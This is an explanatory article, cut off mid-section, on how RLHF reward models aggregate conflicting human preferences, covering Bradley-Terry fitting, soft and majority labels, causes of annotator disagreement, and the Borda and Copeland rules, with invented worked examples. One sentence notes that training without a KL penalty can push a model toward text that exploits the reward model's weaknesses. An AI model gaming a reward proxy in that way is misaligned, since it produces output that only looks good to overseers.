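# One score or a distribution: how human preferences are aggregated in AI alignment and evaluation

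## How human judgments become a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgments of their responses. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to many thousands of these choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is now one part of a longer training process, and public leaderboards use the same kind of comparison to rank finished systems.

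Annotators, the people who do the judging, often disagree. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that fitting a scoring model to conflicting judgments is a way of aggregating preferences, and that it settles trade-offs between people's values without making clear how. They therefore study it with social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many individual preferences into one collective decision, which developed around the study of voting.

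The usual approach, scalar aggregation, combines many people's judgments into one number per response (or per AI system). The alternatives, forms of distributional aggregation, produce output that keeps some information about how the judgments differ. "Distribution" is ambiguous here because at least four different things can have one.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A newly built language model only continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the standard recipe, corrects this by training the model on good example answers. But such answers are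 expensive to write, and matters like tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

In the second stage, annotators read a prompt (the user's request) and two responses, and choose one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The annotator chose the second, and most others would probably agree. Developers use comparisons like this to train a reward model, which scores responses. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small component that outputs a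 single number.

In the third stage the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the score, $\pi$ the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model at the start of this stage. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers need the second term because the reward model is only a proxy. Liu and colleagues warn that without this term, training can push the language model toward text that exploits the proxy's weaknesses and is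 no better for the reader.

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made this recipe the norm, needed little data by current standards. Lambert puts the totals at roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. Recipes in 2026 are longer, though the central scoring step has changed less than the rest. Developers repeat the stages over many rounds, add training on problems whose answers a program can check, and sometimes train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. AI judges now supply some of the comparisons, though companies do not publish the proportions. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

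### The Bradley-Terry model

Scores and choices are different kinds of thing, and something has to connect them. Most reward models rely on an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

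The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) gives 80%. Adding ten points to every score leaves the gaps and the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore have no absolute level, and two excellent responses can have the same gap as two terrible ones.

To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss, a number that is large when the model's probabilities sit badly with the recorded choices. For one comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, it is

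$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.22 if the reward model gave the chosen response an 80% chance of being preferred, and 1.61 if it gave only a 20% chance. In the second case, the rejected response has the higher score, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order.

The formula implies an explanation of why people disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version in which each response has one underlying score, random noise disturbs it at the moment of judgment, and the annotator picks whichever response comes out higher. Disagreement between two annotators is then treated the same way as one annotator choosing differently on two occasions. That seems about right for the South African president example, but it is much less plausible when people want different things.

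### Majority labels and soft labels

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, and four choose A. A developer can record this as a majority label ("A wins") or as a soft label, which keeps the observed vote share of 0.8. Both fit into the same loss. With $q$ for the label and $z$ for the score gap between A and B,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,q \log \sigma(z) + (1-q)\log(1-\sigma(z))\,\big]$$

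The slope of this loss with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z) - q$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the label. For a soft label of 0.8, this happens at a gap of 1.39. A majority label sets $q = 1$ whether the annotators split 51 to 49 or agree unanimously. No finite gap then minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores of A and B apart until other comparisons limit the gap or training ends.

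The minority's votes are therefore lost before the Bradley-Terry formula is applied, when somebody counts the votes and keeps only the winner. If the developer had instead entered the five votes as five separate comparisons, their losses would add up to exactly five times the soft-label loss. Halpern and colleagues' survey reports that many prominent deployments keep only the winner and treat the remaining votes as noise. Strength of preference tends to be lost too. Lambert notes that some early work asked annotators to mark their preference on an eight-point scale but still reduced the answer to a binary signal for training.

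*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that soft labels have improved predictions in several settings, but they have limits. Five annotators are a small sample. If the true vote share in the population is 80%, all five will agree about one time in three. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025), which used annotator agreement as soft labels in the Bradley-Terry loss, also showed that such labels can be hard to use effectively. The deeper limit is that, as Fang and colleagues argue, a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A gap of 1.39, for example, could mean that everyone mildly prefers A but sometimes chooses B, or that four people in five always choose A and the fifth never does.

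### The grant example

The difference is easier to see in a small invented population, adapted from a case in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). In the original case, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant, which seriously harms the students who need it.

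In this version, the chatbot can respond in three ways to a question about paying for college. Response G explains a grant for low-income students, M mentions it briefly, and N omits it. The table gives each response's utility, meaning how much it is worth to a student. All the numbers are invented.

| Students | Share | N (omits) | M (mentions) | G (explains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
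| Low income | 20% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average utility | | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Suppose each student votes for whichever of two responses is worth more to them. High-income students rank N over M over G, and low-income students rank them the other way round. N therefore beats M, M beats G, and N beats G, each by 80 to 20. The average values give the opposite ranking. G averages 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.60, M averages 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.54, and N averages 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50. Moving from N to G lowers the value for each high-income student by 0.10 and raises it for each low-income student by 0.90, but votes don't record the sizes of these changes.

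A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these votes puts N first and G last because it ranks responses by their average vote share against the alternatives (their Borda score). Whether this ranking is a mistake depends partly on one's ethics. Averaging one student's 0.90 with another's 0.10 assumes that both numbers lie on a common scale, and some economists and philosophers reject such comparisons between people. They could still agree that the votes alone omit information a designer would want.

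### Four things a distribution can be over

The simplest distribution is the split of votes on one pair, which is 80% to 20% for N against M. A soft label is an estimate of this split.

A second kind of distribution is over the utilities of one response. In the grant example, G is worth 0.50 to 80% of students and 1.00 to the other 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that output such a distribution for each response instead of a single number. The spread comes from what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model as input. Here, the hidden context is the student's income. More data would not shrink this spread, unlike the uncertainty of a model that has seen too few comparisons, although both may appear as a wide curve on a chart.

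A separate spread for each response does not record which people hold which views. Suppose the 20% who value G at 1.00 were different people from the 20% who value N at 0.10. Each response would have the same spread as before, but N would now beat G by only 60 to 40. Recording who holds which views requires a distribution over whole reward functions, each of which scores every response from a single point of view. The grant population has two such functions, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train sets of reward functions whose weighted preferences match the vote shares. They note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares, so a good match does not reveal the real groups. For example, a population in which 60% rank N over M over G, 20% rank N over G over M, and 20%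 rank M over G over N would also split 80 to 20 on every pair, as the grant votes do, even though nobody in it puts G first.

The fourth distribution is over the responses that a system produces. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) call the aim of matching the frequencies of a system's answers to those in a stated population distributional pluralism. This is one branch of pluralistic alignment, which treats differences between people's values as part of the target. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), much work has measured how far models fall short of this aim, but few papers try to train for it.

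Accurate scores do not guarantee varied responses. The best solution to the training objective above multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1.39, which accurately reflects an 80% vote for one of them, the trained model produces them at odds of 4 to 1 when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about a million to one, so the model almost never produces the response the minority preferred.

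Many disputes about disagreement in AI training come from confusing these four objects, or from not saying whose distribution is meant. Wu and Bodhwani argue that existing work often conflates what a model should do, whose preferences define success and what evidence would show it. They imagine two groups of equal size that choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that reverses the two figures. The model matches the overall rate of 50% exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a related objection that no single user sees the spread of outputs across all users, because each one gets a response that depends on the views they have just expressed. Defenders of distributional pluralism can accept this and still hold that the overall spread matters. In the grant example, a chatbot that gave N to a random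 80% of students and G to the rest would match the population's first choices exactly, but a low-income student would get an explanation of the grant only one time in five.

Two questions remain. What does a single score lose when people disagree? And when a method keeps more of the disagreement, does it still predict people's judgments accurately where the system is used, with people, prompts and tasks that differ from those in the data?

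## Why annotators disagree

In the grant example, students vote differently because they need different things, and they would vote the same way next week. An 80 to 20 split can also come from people who are barely paying attention, or who like both responses and pick one more or less at random. A developer has much less reason to preserve such a split.

One prompt in MultiPref, a public dataset of human preferences, is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Two annotators might choose different responses for several reasons. They may want different things from a chatbot. The prompt doesn't mention who the gift is for, so each may have pictured a different recipient. They may have interpreted their instructions differently, with one taking "better" to mean more informative and the other more direct. One of them may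 have chosen without reading the responses. Or one may have no settled view and might choose differently on another day.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the word "variation" for such cases, because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both hold. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation, which it could not. For anyone building a model, this distinction matters more than the choice of word.

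Small samples can make people look more different than they are, which is a separate problem from a reward model's uncertainty when it has too little data. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that the spread of a set of estimates combines the real spread with the error in each estimate. Suppose every annotator prefers the longer response half the time, and a developer estimates each person's taste from ten comparisons. The estimates will typically miss by about 16 percentage points, so some annotators will seem to prefer long answers and others short ones, although they all have the same taste.

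### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets from 2024. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators who score each response from 1 to 5. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting disagreements in which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. The original release of HelpSteer2 had dropped the pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers put them back for this study.

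The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. They agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
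| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

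The mix of reasons depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes requests written to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why refusals matter so much more there. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) did a similar analysis of an Anthropic dataset and traced 28% of low-agreement cases to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. They also found plain mistakes. In one case, a user who had already mentioned board games asked for other date ideas, and the original annotator chose the response that offered more board games.

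Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The categories support only part of this conclusion. When two responses differ in length, a reader can see that length is a plausible reason to choose either one, but not whether the person who chose the shorter one generally likes short answers.

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. The team then tested whether a small gap could identify pairs with strong disagreement. They measured the chance that such a pair had a smaller gap than a pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing would give 0.5. Every model that outputs a single score did worse than guessing, with results between 0.40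 and 0.49.

This was true even of Bradley-Terry models trained on every annotator's vote, which amounts to using soft labels. This may be partly because a small gap can also mean that everyone thinks the two responses are equally good. The language model judge the team tested had a similar problem, declaring a winner in 74% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73% of pairs with an agreed winner.

### Whether people repeat their judgments

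In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same survey question months apart. Later researchers called such answers non-attitudes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI training data has the same problem, and that developers should check whether labels express preferences before debating how to combine them. The paper also describes constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and measurement artifacts, which come from a confusing or badly designed task.

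Their evidence comes from PRISM, where people gave ratings on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. They also report that the median annotator's ratings differed by that much in 56% of cases. Both figures can be right only if the people who supplied most of the cases were much more consistent than the median annotator, so the 56% should not be read as the share of unreliable labels.

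The team then classified 44 exact repeats, chosen because their scores differed by 15 points or more. They labelled 57% of them non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". Another 32% were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Because the sample included only unstable ratings, these percentages don't measure how common instability is. The classification also relies on content, so a greeting counts as a non-attitude largely because the researchers think nobody could have a real preference about it.

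A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. When the same person rated two differently worded requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. Less consistent people also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results. But high ratings could partly explain why some people were more consistent, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary.

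Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read the responses, found that annotators who disagreed with others were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, which also suggests indecision. But those who agreed were more likely to have re-read, so care seems to matter too.

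A rating can move by 15 points without changing which response a person would choose, so repeated choices are better evidence for RLHF than repeated ratings. They could also show whether an 80% vote for response A comes from people being inconsistent or from people disagreeing with one another. If everyone chooses A four times in five, a person asked twice will give the same answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If four people in five always choose A and the fifth always chooses B, each person will repeat their answer every time. Two different people agree 68% of the time in both populations, so comparing people with one another can't distinguish the two.

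*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how consistently people repeat their own judgments. Ten people returned after three days and again judged a total of 75 pairs of chatbot responses. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when the original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so some of the other 32% may not have been reversals. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Each person judged responses to their own questions, so the results can't be compared with disagreement between people.

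*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) compares how often people disagree with themselves and with each other on older labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text is offensive. Sixteen people labelled the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. They changed their own label 25.8% of the time, while two different people disagreed 33.3% of the time. About three quarters of the disagreement between people is therefore what we would expect from individuals' inconsistency alone, which leaves about a quarter for lasting differences between them. These proportions may not hold for choices between chatbot responses, because the study included none and the researchers deliberately picked items that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

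Some judgments are much more consistent than others. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, every repeated rating was within one point of the first. Judging how similar two responses are is arguably easier than judging which is better.

Many methods don't ask annotators the same question twice, and instead judge them by how often they agree with everyone else. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has one hidden true preference. Their method estimates that preference together with each annotator's error rates, then gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. They add that they don't mean to impose a single correct answer. But in the grant example, low-income students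 always vote against the majority, so the method would probably estimate that they are almost always wrong and count their votes for G as evidence for N. Asking these students each question twice would show that they are perfectly consistent.

### When both responses are acceptable

A forced choice always produces a winner, even when the annotator would have been happy with either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. An annotator may accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia, but still has to reject one.

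In one study, 20 Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or not, and could accept as many as they liked. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, which had three responses each. On 79% of prompts, two or more responses each had the approval of at least two people. Training on a single winner would discard the other approved responses, and on the 41% of prompts with a tie for first place, the choice of winner would be arbitrary.

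The 79% figure shows that people often accept several responses, but it is weak evidence that they share a hidden consensus about which ones are acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses.

Studies that allow ties also find that many disagreements are between a tie and a definite choice rather than between opposite choices. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between annotators were of this kind. Two people comparing research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time.

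Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe how acceptance turns into votes:

$$O = F\,E\,\theta^{*}$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ is the share of people who would consistently endorse each possible set of answers ("only A", "only B" or "both"). The matrix $E$ contains the probabilities that carelessness changes the set a person reports, $F$ contains the probabilities of picking each answer from a given set, and $O$ is the resulting vote share. Suppose 40% of people accept only A, 60% accept both, nobody makes mistakes, and those who accept both pick A two times in three. A then wins 80 to 20, as N did in the grant example, but here nobody objects to the winner. We can't distinguish the two situations from votes alone. The model assumes $E$ and $F$ are the same for everyone, which would hide a careless minority.

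Acceptance can't replace preference either. A low-income student might call M acceptable and still strongly prefer G, so a developer would want to record both judgments.

Disagreement also depends on how the question is asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge pairs of responses both by scoring each response separately and by choosing between them. The students' scores and choices agreed only 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as agreeing with any verdict. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format did so in the other. Many pairs may therefore look contested because of the format used.

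### Data that would separate the causes

| Possible cause | If the same person judges again | Other useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Different values or needs | Usually the same choice | Annotator identifiers, background, choices on related prompts |
| Ambiguous prompt | Could go either way | The same pair with the prompt clarified |
| Different readings of the instructions | Usually the same choice | Stated reasons, more specific instructions |
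| Carelessness | Choices vary | Attention checks, reading times |
| No settled preference | Choices vary despite care | The same pair reworded or in a different order |
| Both responses acceptable | Choices may vary | Separate accept or reject marks, a "both acceptable" option |
| Too few judgments | Doesn't settle it | More annotators and more comparisons |

Having annotators label the same items again does the most to separate lasting differences from passing ones, but it can't show whether a lasting difference comes from people's values or from how they read the instructions. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that disagreement between the two may call for clearer instructions rather than a model that caters to two sets of values. Abercrombie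 and colleagues hoped to distinguish subjective items from ambiguous ones by combining self-agreement with agreement between people. The results didn't match the judgments of the researchers who sorted the items by hand, and those researchers often disagreed with each other.

Repeating every comparison would be expensive, but repeating a small random subset would give a usable estimate of how unstable a dataset's labels are. Annotator identifiers are easy to keep, and without them nobody can link a person's choices across prompts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for developers to release individual labels instead of totals. It also notes that since 2022 the developers of major models have almost stopped reporting who their annotators are or how they train those annotators.

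## What a single learned score computes

Hidden context, such as the students' income in the grant example, affects people's votes but never reaches the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues formalize the idea by giving utility a second argument. Let $u(y,z)$ be the utility of response $y$ when the hidden context is $z$, and let $z$ vary from one judgment to the next according to a distribution $\mathcal{D}_z$. Annotators pick the response with the higher utility, so the vote share of $y$ against $y'$ is

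$$P(y \succ y') = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_z}\big[u(y,z) > u(y',z)\big]$$

with a tie counting as half a vote. In the grant example, $z$ is "high income" with probability 0.8 and "low income" with probability 0.2.

Besides differences between people, the definition of hidden context covers things like the day of the week, how an annotator read the instructions, and random errors of judgment. In one Anthropic dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, and a model trained on the combined data has no information about which criterion they used.

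The model must give each response a single score, so it has to combine the different values of $u(y,z)$. Developers rarely choose the rule for combining them. The loss function implies one, which is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

### The Borda theorem

Under the rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, each voter ranks the $m$ candidates. The top candidate gets $m-1$ points, the next gets $m-2$, and so on down to 0. As Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, explains, this is the same as counting how many one-on-one votes a candidate wins across all voters and opponents. Dividing by the maximum possible total gives the Borda score, which is a response's average vote share against the others:

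$$B(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

A Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks the responses to a prompt by Borda score if every pair of responses appears equally often in the data, the developer has enough votes to know each vote share exactly, and the model can give each response any score.

The proof takes a few lines. For one pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is the predicted vote share minus the real one. Raising $r(y)$ widens all of $y$'s gaps at once, so at the minimum these differences must add up to zero:

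$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y') = (m-1)\,B(y)$$

Adding ½ to each side makes the left side a sum over all the responses, including $y$ itself, because $\sigma(0)$ = ½. This sum is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_{y'} \sigma(t - r(y'))$. The function $f$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so one response has a higher learned score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

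According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in the proof in 1929 while working out how to rate players in a tournament, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Both versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula actually generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in roughly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2023 and explained what it implies when annotators differ.

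The equation also means that the fitted model gets each response's average vote share exactly right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. In practice, developers add a small penalty on large scores to the fit. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the averages then match up to a term proportional to the response's score. Some penalty is necessary because a response that wins every vote would otherwise get an infinite score.

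Real training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Language models usually write new responses for each comparison, so a given response may appear only once. Reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, so they can't set each one freely. Stanford's chapter adds that some kinds of response may be overrepresented. It also notes that different groups of annotators may judge different pairs, which would make a response's score depend partly on who judged it.

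Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a synthetic test that suggests the theorem can still predict well what a model learns when it has to generalize. Each response was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response had utility $a$ for every annotator. From 0.8 upwards, it had utility $2a$ for half of them and 0 for the rest. Average utility is therefore $a$ throughout and rises steadily, but the Borda score falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because half of the annotators rank the responses from that point upwards last. The learned score closely followed the Borda score.

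### Fitting the grant example

In the grant example, N (which omits the grant) beats M (which mentions it) 80 to 20, and both beat G (which explains it) by the same margin. The Borda scores are therefore 0.8 for N, (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 for M, and 0.2 for G. This ranking is the reverse of the ranking by average utility.

By symmetry, the fitted scores are $t$, 0 and $-t$. The equation for N is $\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = 1.6$, which gives $t \approx 0.97$.

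| Pair | Real vote share | Fitted score gap | Predicted vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| N against M | 80% | 0.97 | 72.5% |
| M against G | 80% | 0.97 | 72.5% |
| N against G | 80% | 1.94 | 87.5% |

All three predictions are wrong by 7.5 percentage points, and more data would not help, because score gaps add up. If the model gave N odds of 4 to 1 against M, and M odds of 4 to 1 against G, it would have to give N odds of 16 to 1 against G, or 94%. But the same 80% of students decide all three votes, so the real odds for N against G are also 4 to 1. The fit is a compromise that gives N 72.5% against M and 87.5% against G, which matches N's actual average of 80%.

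The last stage of training changes the model's behaviour according to these scores. Stanford's chapter states that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, raises each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score. Halpern and colleagues make the weaker claim that responses with higher Borda scores get larger increases. The grant example shows why the weaker claim is correct. N's Borda score is four times G's, but with $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of N over G by $e^{1.94}$, or about 7.

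### Average utility and extreme preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by average utility if annotators differ around that average in the same way for every response. More precisely, the deviations of annotators' utilities from each response's average must have the same distribution for every response and be independent across responses. The proof also requires a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. These assumptions are plausible for a factual question where everyone wants a correct answer but occasionally misjudges one.

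The grant example violates both parts of the condition. The remainders are +0.10 for high-income students and −0.40 for low-income students for N, −0.10 and +0.40 for G, and tiny for M. The distributions therefore differ, and low-income students both lose most from N and gain most from G.

The same paper also shows that a response's Borda score equals its average position in the annotators' individual rankings, on a scale from 0 for last place to 1 for first. The score therefore ignores how strongly each annotator prefers one response to another. A low-income student's utilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 1.00 and a high-income student's utilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 both become 0, ½ and 1. If low-income students' utility for G were 100 instead of 1, G's Borda score would still be 0.2.

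Whether this is a defect depends on the case. The following example restates one from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs in terms of three groups of annotators.

| Annotators | Share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Second group | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Third group | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda score | | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

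A has by far the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but a Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% of annotators rank A last and get no utility from it.

B might well appeal more to someone who cares about broad acceptability. Halpern and colleagues say Borda's main attraction is that it favours compromises over responses that delight some people and repel others. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. A rule based on rankings also avoids comparing one person's utilities with another's.

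In the grant example, N wins under Borda even though low-income students strongly object to it. This contradicts Halpern and colleagues, who write that Borda selects the response that no subgroup strongly objects to. It is also a more serious problem than the critics' usual complaint, that Borda favors bland responses. M is the obvious compromise, but it can't win as long as both groups rank it second, because its Borda score is 0.5 whatever the sizes of the groups. Borda protects people from a response they rank last only if there are enough of them, so I would be wary of any general claim that it protects minorities.

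### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

If the developer replaces each vote share with the majority's choice before fitting, every share in the theorem becomes 1 or 0, and a response's average share becomes the fraction of its opponents that it beats. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win. The ranking in the grant example stays the same, since N wins two contests, M one and G none. In the A, B, C example, A moves from second place to first.

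In practice, a majority label comes from a small panel, so the result falls somewhere between the two rules. If one annotator labels each comparison, the majority label is that annotator's vote, and the fit follows Borda. If a new panel of three labels each comparison, a 60% vote share produces a majority label 65% of the time, and a 90% share does so 97% of the time. B still leads A narrowly, by 0.662 to 0.648. With panels of five, the figures become 68% and 99%, and A leads by 0.683 to 0.654, so the number of annotators per comparison determines which response wins here, as well as affecting data quality.

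Copeland agrees with average utility in this example, but not in general, because it treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike. A developer who has only pairwise vote shares also has a limited choice of rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that among rules that award points by rank position, Borda is essentially the only one that can be computed from those shares. Counting first choices, for instance, requires knowing whole rankings. Copeland can also be computed from vote shares, but it doesn't award points by rank position.

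### Near-duplicate responses

The theorem assumes that every pair appears equally often. If some responses appear more often than others, the Borda score becomes a weighted average, and the weights can change the winner even if nobody's preferences change. In the A, B, C example, B comes first only because it does well against C. Suppose the language model that wrote the responses also produced two paraphrases of B, and annotators split evenly between the three versions. B's average vote share falls from 0.65 to 0.575 because it ties with both paraphrases. A's average stays at 0.60, so A moves into first place. Extra paraphrases of C would have helped B instead.

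Some populations are less sensitive to the mixture. In the grant example, 80% of students agree on the whole ranking, so the order is the same for every mixture of N, M and G, although the gaps between the scores would still change.

Language models produce many paraphrases of the same few answers, so near-duplicates could easily enter the data by accident. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes the existing scores, and the two similar responses get nearly equal scores. They prove that the standard fit is not robust in this sense.

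Their remedy is to give each response a weight $w(y)$ and multiply each comparison's loss by the weights of both responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

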